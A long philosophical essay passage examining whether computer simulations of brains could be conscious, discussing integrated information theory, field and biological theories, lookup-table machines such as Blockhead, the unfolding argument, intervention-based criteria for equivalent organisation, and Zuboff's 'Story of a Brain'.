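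Tononi gave several reasons for accepting that the grid is conscious. He argued that a theory of consciousness should be judged by facts rather than intuitions, because science has often overturned common sense, as it did with the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. He also argued that the theory explains why losing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness, even though the cerebellum has about four times as many neurons as the cortex. The theory's explanation is that the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another. Finally, Tononi asked Aaronson to consider the experience of staring at a blank wall. It seems empty but contains a great many locations, related to one another by direction and distance. Tononi thinks that something must produce this structure through its causal relations, and that a grid has relations of the right kind.

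Aaronson replied that we need some clear cases to test a theory of consciousness. If a new thermometer showed boiling water as colder than ice, we would throw away the thermometer. He also asked why the same reasoning about the wall wouldn't apply to a rope. The points on a rope also have an order and distances between them, yet a line of gates scores very low on integrated information.

His best reply starts from a result Tononi counts as a success, that the theory makes the cerebellum unconscious. People who lose their cerebellum can tell us that their own experience has hardly changed, but this doesn't rule out a separate experience that the cerebellum used to have. Most of us dismiss that idea because it seems implausible. If implausibility is good enough evidence there, it should also be good enough evidence that the grid is unconscious.

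I find this convincing as a criticism of how the theory uses its evidence, though it doesn't show that the grid is unconscious. Someone who rejects simulated minds because they seem absurd would also have trouble relying on the theory, since the same measure that rules out consciousness in the simulated brain assigns an enormous amount of it to a motionless ring of gates.

### Is experience identical to causal structure?

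These calculations show that the computer's hardware has a different causal structure from the system it simulates, but someone could accept them all and still think that the simulation is conscious. To conclude that the computer's experience differs too, we also need what the theory calls an explanatory identity, the claim that every property of an experience is a property of a complex's causal structure. A functionalist would say that φ and Φ measure something real but that experience depends on something else. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes the theory as a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism because it implies that no program could make a conventional computer conscious in the way we are.

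*Consciousness* supports the identity by comparing consciousness to mass. Just as a computer simulation of a giant star doesn't bend the space around the computer, a simulated brain wouldn't be conscious. But the comparison won't persuade a functionalist, who doesn't think consciousness is like mass.

Evidence from human brains is more useful, though less specific than the theory. Marshall and colleagues point to a test in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the electrical response is. The results reliably distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones, such as some stages of sleep and anaesthesia. This supports the idea that consciousness needs a brain whose parts interact in varied ways. But the test doesn't measure φ, and Marshall and colleagues accept that approximate measures of integrated information aren't reliable tests of the theory.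 The test also doesn't show whether a computer's proper grain is a gate or a full cycle of the processor.

It may be possible to test exclusion more directly, because the theory predicts that the grain with the most integrated information in the brain should match the finest details and shortest intervals that people can consciously perceive. A match would be some evidence for exclusion. A functionalist could answer that the brain also carries out the relevant functions at that grain. Marshall and colleagues suggest that evolution may have made function and experience go together in humans, which would make it hard to find a human experiment that separates them.

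## Could consciousness need physical interaction that a program does not reproduce?

According to integrated information theory, a silicon brain could be conscious if its units acted on one another in the right pattern. On other views, even that machine might lack experience, because a brain does more than pass signals between cells.

### Brain rhythms and living cells

In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two kinds of brain activity. In one, neurons fire and release chemicals that make other neurons more or less likely to fire. In the other, charged particles called ions move back and forth across the membranes of many cells at once, producing slow electrical rhythms that span large parts of the brain. Electrodes on the scalp can detect these rhythms. The rhythms affect when neurons fire, and the firing affects the rhythms,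 but the two are partly distinct.

These rhythms change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention, but they might still be a by-product. *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) describes an experiment on flies that suggests a closer connection with attention. Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one, flickering at different rates. The flicker of whichever object a fly attended to appeared in its brain activity. Flies usually prefer larger objects, but after the researchers paired the small one with light that activated a reward circuit, the flies attended to it more often. The brain's own beta rhythm, at 20 to 30 cycles per second, then synchronised with the small object's flicker.

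The researchers changed what the fly found rewarding, not the rhythm itself, so the rhythm could still be an effect of attention. Godfrey-Smith thinks there is better evidence in a human study, where an electrical device on the scalp made a slow rhythm more synchronised and people did better at memory tasks. But better memory isn't the same as a change in experience. The philosopher Ned Block has asked why flickering electric lights don't have obvious effects on experience if the brain's rhythms matter so much. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

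He has another reason for taking the rhythms seriously. At any moment, your experience includes whatever you are attending to, along with your mood, energy level, background sounds and how your body feels. A large-scale pattern of activity that many things modify at once seems to have the right structure to explain this. Other things could have that structure too, including a computer's stored state if many inputs affected it together, so the comparison supports looking for a global state but doesn't show that the state has to consist of moving ions.

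Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, makes a similar case about the chemistry that keeps cells alive. Inside a cell, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by biasing this random motion. Living systems also change how they will respond in future just by operating, whereas engineers design computers to avoid such changes unless a program calls for them. He thinks that a computer doesn't do everything a brain does, not that silicon is the wrong material for a system that does. He describes his view as a more fine-grained kind of functionalism.

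A program could represent a brain rhythm by storing its strength at each point on a grid and updating the numbers very quickly. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues that this isn't enough for consciousness, because the machine needs a version of the rhythm itself. He thinks future hardware might have one if it contained something like cell membranes and the sizes and shapes of its parts affected its rhythms. In *Simulation Scenarios* (2025), he gives a 10% probability that conscious, roughly humanlike simulations are possible.

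### McFadden's electromagnetic field

The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden thinks the important physical process is the brain's electromagnetic field. In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, McFadden (2020) argues that consciousness combines many pieces of information at a single moment, which neither logic gates nor networks of neurons can do. A logic gate's output depends on its inputs, but the inputs may have changed by the time the output appears. A chain of neurons has the same problem. McFadden says that gates and neurons integrate information in time, whereas the electromagnetic field integrates it in space, because the field at any point depends on the combined effect of the surrounding charges.

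In McFadden's theory, each neuron disturbs the brain's electromagnetic field when it fires, and the field in turn affects channels in other neurons' membranes that open in response to voltage. One neuron's disturbance reaches only about 80 micrometres, a range that includes at most about 200 neurons, but many neurons firing together can produce a much larger effect. McFadden therefore predicts that conscious information is associated with synchronised firing. His theory also requires the field to act back on the neurons. Otherwise, he writes in *The CEMI Field Theory*, a conscious field would be a "ghost in the machine".

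The distinction between time and space establishes less than McFadden wants. At any instant, the electric field at a point has only a strength and a direction. Many arrangements of charge could produce the same values, so they don't encode all their sources, just as a gate's output doesn't encode all its inputs. McFadden compares the field to a television signal that phones can pick up anywhere, but a phone recovers the programme from changes in the signal over time. The whole field contains more information than one point does, but so does a whole network of neurons. McFadden still has to explain why spreading information through one field unites it into one experience.

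### Can a field affect neurons without synapses?

Neurons can influence one another through electric fields, without a synapse between them. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic coupling. It is hard to study in an intact brain because the same neurons usually also affect each other through synapses.

Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, separated the two influences by cutting slices of visual cortex in half. The halves still touched, but no synapses connected them. The tissue produced bursts of activity on its own, about one every four seconds. The researchers applied tiny amounts of the neurotransmitter glutamate to one half to control how often its bursts occurred, and recorded both halves with electrodes.

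Each burst produced a field in the other half with about 4.3% of the original amplitude. In a separate test, the field crossed a Teflon barrier, which ruled out glutamate leaking across. When the researchers made the bursts in one half more or less frequent, the other half's rhythm tended to change in the same direction, after about 17 seconds on average. They detected this in 10 of 16 slices. Across 15 such changes in ten slices, the change in one half accounted for 42% of the variation in the other. These were apparently the ten slices that responded, so the figure probably overstates the effect across all 16.

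As a further check, the researchers turned one half upside down. The field still crossed the cut, but it no longer altered the other half's rhythm in the three slices tested. We would expect this if the field acts on neurons by producing a voltage difference along their length, because the neurons then have to line up with the field.

The experiment is good evidence that a field produced by neurons can change what other neurons do, but much weaker evidence that the field is conscious, because the rhythm in the slices resembles that of deep sleep and nobody was measuring experience. The effect on a single neuron is also small. *Immediate neurophysiological effects of transcranial electrical stimulation* reports that a field of one volt per metre changes the voltage in the body of a typical cortical neuron by about 0.2 millivolts. This is similar to the neuron's own electrical noise and much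 smaller than the background activity from its synapses. Weak fields can still shift the timing of a neuron's spikes without changing how often it fires.

Ephaptic coupling also occurs where it seems to contribute little to experience. *Coordination of spike timing among the neurons of the cerebellum* reports that the coupling lets neighbouring cells in the cerebellum align their firing, yet people who lose their cerebellum remain conscious. McFadden could answer that only some fields have the right complexity, but we can't tell which ones from the coupling alone.

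An older experiment by Karl Lashley and his colleagues seemed to count against all field theories. They put gold foil and metal pins into the visual cortex of monkeys to disrupt its electric currents, and found no effect on the monkeys' vision. Hunt and MacIver (2026), who favour field theories, respond in *A historical review of ephaptic field research* that the metal wouldn't have blocked fields that run all through the tissue. If they are right, Lashley's result is at most weak evidence against field theories.

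### Seth on simulating a living brain

In 2025, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He uses "biological naturalism" to mean that only living systems, though not necessarily all of them, are conscious.

Seth first questions whether everything important in a brain is computation in the standard sense, which means changing symbols step by step according to rules. Such a computation depends on the order of its steps but not on their timing. A program can wait a millisecond or a year between two steps and still carry out the same computation, but a brain can't wait like that. Continuous fields and neurotransmitters that spread freely through tissue may also do things that a computation can only approximate.

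A brain also has nothing like the division between software and hardware. Seth cites a study in which some of a neuron's spikes seem to protect it from harmful chemicals that build up inside it, so the spikes that carry signals may also help keep the cell alive. Running a program doesn't rebuild the computer, whereas living cells continually rebuild their own parts and maintain the boundary between themselves and their surroundings, which Seth calls autopoiesis.

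Seth points out that a computer simulating the weather stays dry. Like Chalmers's example of undigested food, this shows that simulating something needn't produce it. Seth adds that a simulation is guaranteed to produce what it simulates only if computation is enough to produce it. So making a brain simulation more accurate doesn't guarantee that it will be conscious, unless we already assume computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness.

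This is a fair objection to treating accuracy as proof, but Seth accepts that his arguments don't disprove computational functionalism. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

### A 2026 argument from thermodynamics

Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, try to state the physical conditions for life without requiring biological chemistry. Their example is a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas containing grains of dust. The grains repel one another, but a steady flow of charged particles can also create attractions that hold them in patterns such as spirals. The spirals in turn channel this flow, and if it stops, the grains disperse.

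Hinrichs and colleagues propose four conditions that a system must meet before we can reasonably attribute life to it:

- Energy flows through it continuously, and it releases entropy into its surroundings.
- Its internal processes help to maintain one another.
- It actively maintains information that affects what it does next.
- Random disturbances can move it between stable states without destroying it.

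They argue that any artificial candidate for consciousness must meet at least the physical conditions that plasmas meet, though they don't claim that plasmas are alive. In their view, a simulation of a plasma fails to meet them because someone can pause it indefinitely and restart it, so nothing in it has to keep going to continue existing.

The ability to pause a system is a poor test, however. Some small animals, such as tardigrades, can dry out, almost stop their metabolism and revive years later. And a simulation that has no experience while paused could still have experience while running. The requirement that a system help maintain itself is more plausible, and an ordinary computer clearly fails it. But the plasmas meet it only partly, since a laboratory has to supply their voltage and gas. We would also need a reason to think that experience, and not just life, depends on self-maintenance.

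### Can a program include the missing process?

A functionalist can argue that if the rhythm, field or metabolism changes how other parts of the brain behave, a program can include it as another interaction, and that otherwise it makes no difference to function.

The two-unit network gives a simple example. Suppose A and B produce a field whenever both are 1, and the field stops B from changing:

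F = 1 if A and B are both 1, and otherwise 0
next A = B
next B = B if F is 1, and otherwise not A

The network stays at 11 with the field, F, but goes from 11 to 10 without it. A program that leaves out F computes the wrong next state, but the programmer can correct it by adding F. If an experimenter then changes the stored value of F from 1 to 0 before the processor uses it, B becomes 0, so the simulated field affects the simulated unit B.

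Researchers already build models of this kind. In *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, Jæger and Tveito (2026) simulate the inside of neurons, their membranes and the space around them together, so that each affects the others. Rebollo and colleagues used a model in which two patches of cortex interact only through electric fields.

Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies to Godfrey-Smith that the parts of a computer really do affect one another in patterns of oscillation, so the computer does more than represent a rhythm. He thinks the real disagreement is over how abstractly we can describe the brain's dynamics without leaving out something consciousness needs.

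Godfrey-Smith objects that no silicon system could match a brain exactly. A process might take a millisecond longer, and small differences would build up as surgeons replaced more neurons with silicon. Chalmers answers that brains are noisy, so they can't rely on perfect timing, and that a simulation only has to behave as some human brain might have. Godfrey-Smith responds that noise is part of how living systems work, and that brains keep changing their own rules.

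Chalmers is more convincing about small errors. Two exact copies of a living brain would also drift apart because of noise, and we wouldn't conclude that one of them had lost consciousness. Godfrey-Smith's objection is stronger if the differences eventually make the simulation do things a brain could not. Whether that would happen is partly an empirical question, and a programmer can try to reduce the differences by adding more detail, including the noise and the changing rules.

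### What if experience is the process itself?

The functionalist reply works best against the view that the process matters because of what it does. It doesn't refute the view that experience is identical to the field, or to the activity of living cells. On that view, a program could reproduce everything the field does and still leave out the experience.

We can replace the field in the small network with a wire and a gate, and the network will still go through the same sequence of states. The wire carries B's value back to B, and the gate makes B's next value 1 whenever B is 1 or A is 0. A functionalist who cares only about how A and B depend on each other would say that nothing important has changed, but someone who identifies experience with the field would say that we had removed the only thing that matters for experience.

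*In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) distinguishes several ways experience could depend on biology. An experience could be identical with a biological state, exist because of a distinct biological state, or be linked to one by a law of nature. If any of these held for all experience, a non-biological machine could not be conscious. None of them requires the biological state to do something a machine couldn't imitate.

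But someone who defends such a view needs a reason to choose one process over the others, and evidence from human brains won't easily provide one. Saad points out that even if experience perfectly matched a neural state in humans, it could match the role that state plays just as well. If switching off a rhythm made people unconscious, a functionalist could say that the rhythm had played a necessary role. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to replace the process while keeping its role, and the resulting person would still say she was conscious, whichever explanation was right.

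Chalmers's fading qualia argument also applies here. A defender of the field view can give the same reply as the single-source critic, with the same drawback. McFadden faces a further difficulty because he wants the field to explain what people say and do. A simulated field could help explain what a simulated person says in the same way, so he needs another reason to think that only the physical field comes with experience.

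### Machines whose parts interact directly

These views could all rule out consciousness in an ordinary brain simulation, but their reasons differ from the single-source argument's. Suppose engineers give every artificial neuron its own circuit and connect the circuits with wires. The neurons affect one another without a shared processor, so the single-source argument doesn't apply. But the machine still isn't alive, and it may have no large-scale rhythm or field that changes what its parts do. Godfrey-Smith's complaint about writing numbers to memory would also apply if the circuits only exchanged numbers that represented a rhythm.

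Someone could build a processor out of living neurons and use it to simulate a brain. The processor would have a metabolism and perhaps rhythms of its own, but the simulated neurons would still affect one another only through the processor.

According to McFadden's theory, consciousness requires a shared intermediary. In his view, neurons can't unite their information through separate connections alone. They also need a single field that all of them affect and that affects them in return. A processor is also a single thing through which many parts affect one another, so he can't object to it merely for being shared. He would have to object that it handles the signals in sequence instead of combining them in a field.

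## Does mutual interaction matter if a system without it gives the same outputs?

If a machine could behave exactly like a conscious person with no mutual interaction among its parts, it seems less important whether neurons affect one another through synapses, a processor or a field. The simplest such machine would look up everything it says.

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that converses without mutual interaction among its parts. A conversation of limited length can go only finitely many ways, so programmers with unlimited time could write out all the sensible conversations in advance. The machine finds the conversation so far in its memory and prints the next line. Block argued that it could pass for a person without being intelligent, so intelligence must depend partly on how a machine arrives at its answers.

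Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes a version with a body. A computer takes the place of the brain and exchanges radio signals with the body's senses and muscles. At every moment it does the following:

1. It turns the signals from the senses into a string of characters.
2. It finds that string in the first column of the spreadsheet that is currently open.
3. It sends the muscles the signals given in the second column.
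4. It closes the sheet and opens the one whose number is in the third column.

Philosophers call the result Blockhead. Unlike the tape machine, Blockhead responds correctly to any input. But nothing in it corresponds to a neuron, and no entry ever changes another; the only thing that changes is which sheet is open.

The lookup table would be too large to build. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky considers a table for conversations of twenty ten-word remarks in a language with 850 words, which would need 7.6 × 10^585 entries.

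### Where did the table come from?

Yudkowsky doesn't think the table is conscious, but he thinks its statements about consciousness must come from consciousness somewhere. Only a tiny fraction of possible tables give humanlike answers, so something has to explain why the machine contains one of them. The obvious explanation is that someone ran a detailed model of a brain on every possible sequence of inputs and stored the results. In that case, Yudkowsky says, the consciousness was in the calculation. The table is like a mobile phone, which can produce speech about consciousness because a person is speaking at the other end.

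If someone made lookup tables at random and then picked a humanlike one, the consciousness would be in whatever did the picking. Yudkowsky thinks a table drawn by pure chance wouldn't be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs.

This explains why the table gives the outputs it does, but it doesn't show that the table lacks experience. Human brains are improbable too, and we can trace their structure back to natural selection, but we don't conclude that natural selection has our experiences. The comparison with a phone is persuasive because we already think too little happens inside a phone for it to be conscious. Yudkowsky also assumes that the original calculation was conscious, which a single-source critic would deny if a processor carried out the calculation.

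### Pelczar's demon

Pelczar defends Blockhead. He holds that any system with the same inputs and outputs as your brain has a mind just like yours, whatever happens between input and output. He identifies beliefs and intelligence with input-output properties. He makes the weaker claim that laws of nature tie experience to those properties, and supports it with a version of Chalmers's argument about switching between a neural circuit and its backup.

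The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that Blockhead is static, because its responses are all written down beforehand, whereas a person's earlier thoughts help cause her later ones. Pelczar answers that Blockhead's past does affect its future, because the sheets it has already used and the inputs it has received determine which sheet is open now.

Pelczar also denies that it matters whether the responses are written down. Suppose that before you were born, a demon listed in a notebook every way your brain could respond. Your brain's state at one moment has no power to produce the next, so the demon has to put your brain into each new state. He chooses the state by consulting the notebook, your brain's earlier states and the present input. Pelczar thinks you would still have all your beliefs and desires.

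The demon does much the same job as a processor that reads and rewrites every neuron, so the example is a good reason to doubt that a go-between destroys a mind. It gives less support to the idea that Blockhead has a mind. A brain under the demon's control still has separate neurons, and changing one can affect what the demon does to the others, whereas Blockhead has no neurons.

### The Number Mapper and the dial

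Shiller's Number Mapper, which stores a whole brain state as one number, falls between Blockhead and an ordinary simulation. Its table has an entry for each combination of brain state and sensory input, while Blockhead needs one for each possible history of inputs. If the two-unit network has an outside input that can be 0 or 1, the Number Mapper needs eight entries however long the network runs, but Blockhead needs two for the first step, four for the second and 1,024 for the tenth.

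Like the dial, the Number Mapper has no separate part for each unit. Suppose a register holds the dial's position as a two-digit binary number, so that positions 0 to 3 become 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first digit happens to equal A, but the second shows only whether A and B differ. Flipping the first digit therefore changes both A and B. To change A alone, an experimenter has to flip both digits.

The Number Mapper's numbering is arbitrary, so she would have no such simple rule. To make one silent neuron fire, she would have to look up the number for the brain state that differs only in that neuron, and the new number might share few digits with the old one.

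Once she has entered the right number, though, the machine moves to the right next state. It therefore gives correct answers about what would happen if a neuron changed, despite having no neurons. Blockhead can't always do this, because it has a sheet for every history of inputs, and there may be no history that leads to the brain state a surgeon creates by silencing a single cell.

### The unfolding argument

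The unfolding argument makes a point similar to Blockhead's but uses a type of network that engineers already build, whereas a neuroscientist might ignore Blockhead because nobody could ever test one.

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) compares two kinds of neural network. In a recurrent network, signals can travel in loops, so a unit can affect itself through other units. In a feedforward network, signals travel only from the input to the output. Some theories say that consciousness requires loops. Integrated information theory, for example, gives every feedforward network a φ of zero. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory says that the first sweep of activity through the visual system is unconscious, and that consciousness begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones.

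An engineer unfolds a recurrent network by making a new copy of each unit for every time step. In the two-unit network, A₀ and B₀ hold the starting values. A₀ sends a signal to B₁, and B₀ sends one to A₁. A₁ then sends a signal to B₂, and B₁ sends one to A₂, and so on. No copy sends a signal to an earlier one. Eleven copies of each unit are enough to match the original network's outputs for ten steps.

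Doerig and colleagues rely on a more general result, that feedforward and recurrent networks can each approximate any input-output function as closely as we like. Feedforward networks often need many more neurons, and Doerig and colleagues think this is why brains have loops, since a brain has to fit inside a skull. As a practical example, they mention that both kinds of network learned to play Atari video games better than people do.

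The unfolded circuit has direct interaction but not mutual interaction, a distinction the single-source argument tends to overlook. Its units act directly on other units, with no processor in between, but a unit's influence never returns to it. In the processor version, the influence goes both ways but always passes through the processor. Someone who thinks consciousness needs mutual interaction has to deny that the unfolded circuit is conscious, even though it has no central source.

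The argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it bases on people's reports about their experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because how the brain produces consciousness is what they want to find out.

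Suppose an unfolded network reports seeing a red square just as a person would. If the network is conscious, loops aren't necessary for consciousness, and a theory like Lamme's is false. If the theory's supporters deny that the network is conscious, no experiment could support their denial, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is outside science.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the sound-processing areas of a patient's brain with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same spikes as the old tissue, so the rest of the brain works as before. The patient still says that the drizzle of the rain is music to her ears. They argue that stimulating her brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses wouldn't help distinguish the implant from the old tissue, because the stimulation is just another input.

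An engineer can also make φ as high as she likes without changing a feedforward network's outputs. She can insert a device with a very high φ, such as Aaronson's grid, and then add a second feedforward network that undoes the device's effect.

### Can researchers look inside?

The fourth premise is the easiest to question. A researcher who looks inside the two networks can see which one has loops, but she needs a reason to treat loops as a sign of consciousness.

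Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, propose that researchers restrict the systems on which they build the science of consciousness, rather than its methods. Researchers could first find out which brain activity goes with people's reports, and only then use what they had learned to consider unfolded networks. Other sciences treat imitations in the same way. For example, smoke above a forest is good evidence of a fire, even though a smoke machine can make smoke without one.

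This answers the objection that such theories are outside science, but it doesn't show that any of them is true, because in people the loops may always occur together with the functions they serve.

In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply that integrated information theory disconnects consciousness from everything measurable. Consciousness would then have no effect on what people say, so we couldn't trust their reports of it, even though the theory bases its starting points on such reports.

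But an unfolded twin doesn't make a person's own reports untrustworthy. A singer's vocal cords produce her voice, even though a loudspeaker can reproduce it. Similarly, a brain's loops can be among the causes of what a person says, even if a network without loops could produce the same words.

*Time consciousness* objects instead that the unfolding argument treats a network as receiving an input at one moment and giving an output at a later one. If experience is continuous, matching a system's outputs at separate moments might leave something out.

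### Does the argument prove too much?

Doerig and colleagues say that the argument does not apply to functionalist theories. In one of these, global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. They describe a feedforward version in which one network copies information from layer to layer and other networks can read it at any layer, so the information is broadcast without loops.

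Blockhead casts doubt on this exemption. It gives the same outputs as a brain but broadcasts nothing, so by the same four premises no report could show that broadcasting matters. *When philosophical nuance matters* traces the dispute to how finely each side describes a function. Doerig and colleagues describe functions more coarsely than their opponents, who can count the pattern of connections as part of what a system does. But broadcasting, like the pattern of connections, is internal to the system and not just a relation between its inputs and outputs.

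Kleiner and Hoel's *Falsification and consciousness* (2021) developed the point into a general result. To test a theory, a researcher compares the experience the theory predicts from a system's internal activity with the experience she infers from its reports. If the prediction and the inference are independent, someone could replace the system with another that gives the same reports but has different internal activity. For any theory that says even a little about which systems have which experiences, some replacement changes the prediction but not the report, so the theory is false. If the prediction always follows the report, no mismatch is possible and nobody can test the theory.

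The problem therefore affects nearly every theory that ties consciousness to a system's internal workings, such as loops or broadcasting. Hoel later applied the argument to higher-order thought theory, roughly the view that a mental state is conscious when the system has a thought about it. According to *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), a lookup table could replace the required architecture without changing any output. Kleiner and Hoel suggest that researchers may have to change how they test theories of consciousness.

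### When are two states the same?

A researcher with full access to the inside of a machine still has to decide whether an unfolded network does the same thing as the original. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) says that the unfolded network runs an equivalent algorithm but has a different physical causal structure, in which the components don't constrain one another. On that description, a computational functionalist has to count the unfolded network as conscious if the original is.

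Kanai and Ma disagree because they think the computation that matters includes what happens inside the system. In earlier work, they had defined states only by their effects on outputs, so two states counted as the same if they would lead to the same outputs under every future sequence of inputs.

Their example shows why that is too coarse. It is the two-unit network with an outside input, and the output is the value of A:

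next A = B
next B = A XOR input

Suppose the network starts at 00. The inputs 0, 1, 1 take it to 11, and so do the inputs 1, 1, 0. A table of outputs has a separate entry for each of these histories. But given the same later inputs, the table produces the same outputs after either history, so under the old definition the two entries are the same state. Merging all such entries in an unlimited table leaves the same four states as the network, so the old definition doesn't distinguish between the two systems.

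The new definition considers interventions on the inside of a machine as well as its inputs. It also considers readouts, meaning internal variables that an experimenter could observe, alone or together. If R(s, a, w, J) is the sequence of readings on J when the machine starts in state s, undergoes intervention a and then receives inputs w, two states s and t are the same only if:

R(s, a, w, J) = R(t, a, w, J) for every admissible a, w and J

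To compare two machines, we have to match their states, inputs, interventions and readouts one to one, so that matched interventions always have matched effects. The states must also differ physically within the machine, not only in how an observer labels them.

### Three machines with the same outputs

Suppose the network is at 11 and the input stays at 1. An experimenter can leave B alone, force it to 0 for a moment, or hold it at 0.

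| What the experimenter does to B | A now and over the next three steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Forces it to 0 once | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Holds it at 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Kanai and Ma's recurrent machine has one register for A and another for B. The experimenter can force B once or hold it by acting on B's register, and the table lists the results. She can also read that register at any time to learn B's current value.

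In the unfolded circuit, forcing B₀ to 0 gives the expected sequence 1, 0, 0, 1. But holding B at 0 requires forcing B₀, then B₁, then B₂. No single part is B throughout the run, so one intervention on the recurrent machine corresponds to several on the circuit. The readouts don't correspond one to one either.

The third machine stores an output for every history of inputs and has no part for B. Changing a stored output changes that answer but not the later ones. The experimenter could make the later answers fit a different value of B by falsifying the machine's record of past inputs, but she would have to work out the right record herself.

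| Machine | Outputs match the network's | To force B once | To hold B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two registers | Always | Set one register | Keep setting the same register |
| Unfolded circuit | Until its last layer | Set one node | Set a new node at each step |
| Table of outputs | For every history it lists | No part to set | No part to set |

The table of outputs and the unfolded circuit both fail, but the circuit comes much closer to passing. Every momentary change to B has the right consequences in the circuit, which fails only because no lasting part of it holds the value of B. A running program could fail for the same reason if it wrote that value to a new memory address at every step. Kanai and Ma leave open whether having a lasting part matters for consciousness. Their example shows that a theory can distinguish the circuit from the recurrent machine without appealing to what they are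 made of.

### What follows from the framework

Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, and a simulation has the same organisation as a conscious brain, then the simulation has the same conscious properties. They admit that this follows almost at once from their definitions. The conclusion depends entirely on the two assumptions, and a critic can reject either of them.

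The formal case is also much simpler than a brain. It covers systems with finitely many states that change in separate steps and without any element of chance. Brains are noisy and continuous, so no machine will match one exactly. For close matches, Kanai and Ma assume that experience is stable:

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organisation

Here L is a fixed number. If L were 2, a difference of 0.01 in organisation would mean a difference of at most 0.02 in experience. But the bound is an assumption, and nobody yet knows how to measure either difference for a brain. Kanai and Ma say that if tiny physical differences could greatly change an experience, the description of the organisation would have to include them.

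They also leave open whether an ordinary stored-program computer could qualify. That depends on whether its hardware and software together have the right states and respond to interventions in the right way. It also depends on the level of detail at which we compare the machines, which they don't settle. They do require the relevant parts to be active during the actual run.

### Who decides which interventions are admissible?

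Kanai and Ma answer that this depends on the system's own physical organisation, not on an observer. Physical processes must carry the system from one state to the next, and interventions must have lawful effects. Renaming the variables must make no difference. The current state, the input and the intervention must together determine the next state. These conditions exclude a rock with labels and a film of a brain. In the worked example, though, they simply list the admissible interventions.

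The result can depend on which interventions and readouts are allowed. If the only interventions allowed are ordinary inputs and the only readout is the output, the new definition is the same as the old one, and the table passes. If every possible physical interference is allowed, hardly any simulation of a brain passes, because a chip can break in ways that a brain can't.

This matters for the single-source argument because the processor version of the two-unit network has the kind of mismatch that disqualified the unfolded circuit. Suppose the circuit that loads both memory cells gets stuck, so that the processor reads A and B as 0 whatever they contain. With the input at 1, the machine goes to 01 and stays there. To get the same result from the wired units, an experimenter has to disable two separate wires, so one intervention on the processor version corresponds to two on the wired version.

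The processor version has the same organisation as the wired network if only changes to A, B and the input are admissible, but not if faults in the loading circuit are admissible too. Kanai and Ma could say that the loading circuit belongs to a finer grain than A and B. A defender of the unfolded circuit could ask for similar treatment and count all the copies of B as one part at a coarser grain. Kanai and Ma could reply that a register is a single lasting object and a row of copies isn't. That is a good reason to treat the registers as parts, but not to ignore what happens when the machinery they share breaks down. A single-source critic will insist on including such breakdowns because she objects to the sharing.

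## Could neurons driven by a recording still produce an experience?

A lookup table can reproduce a brain's outputs while changing everything that happens inside. Someone could instead use a recording to make every neuron fire exactly as before while removing the neurons' influence on one another. If the experience survived, interaction would matter to consciousness only because it normally makes neurons fire at the right times.

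### Zuboff's story

Zuboff's 1981 short story *The Story of a Brain* is about a young man whose body is rotting, except for his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and stimulate it so that it behaves as it would if he were, for example, looking through a hole in a frozen pond. They believe neural activity determines what a person experiences, so they think he is having that experience without a pond or a body.

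A drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The friends plan to reconnect the severed neurons with wires. A colleague, Cassander, objects that the hemispheres may need to be next to each other, which he calls the condition of proximity. The others reply that the hemispheres couldn't detect that wires connected them. If the friends attached a mouth, it would talk about how much fun the man was having.

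But wires or radio would delay the signals slightly, so the friends instead fix a cartridge to each hemisphere that plays the impulses that hemisphere would have received from the other. This drops the condition that the hemispheres be causally connected. Wires would have carried influence between them, as a processor does between memory cells, but each cartridge plays its program regardless of what the other hemisphere is doing.

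The friends then drop two more conditions, synchronization and topology. If neither hemisphere affects the other, one laboratory can run its half of the pattern today and another can run the other half tomorrow, so synchronization seems unnecessary. Topology, the arrangement of the hemispheres facing each other, seems unnecessary too. People keep dividing the brain in the same way, and a thousand years later each neuron has its own bath, cartridge and operator. By then the operators are again firing the neurons in the right order, but they don't ask why the order matters.

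An operator called Spoilar replaces his worn-out neuron with a new one of the same kind, which drops the condition of neural identity. He realises that one neuron could then stand in for all the others of its kind by firing repeatedly. If order didn't matter either, it would need to fire only once. A second Spoilar puts his neuron in a chain of other neurons and finds that it can still take its turn in the programmed experience. This drops the condition of neural context, which concerns what else a neuron is connected to. He then notices that the operators' own heads already contain neurons of every kind, firing all the time, so the project is pointless because its experiences would occur anyway.

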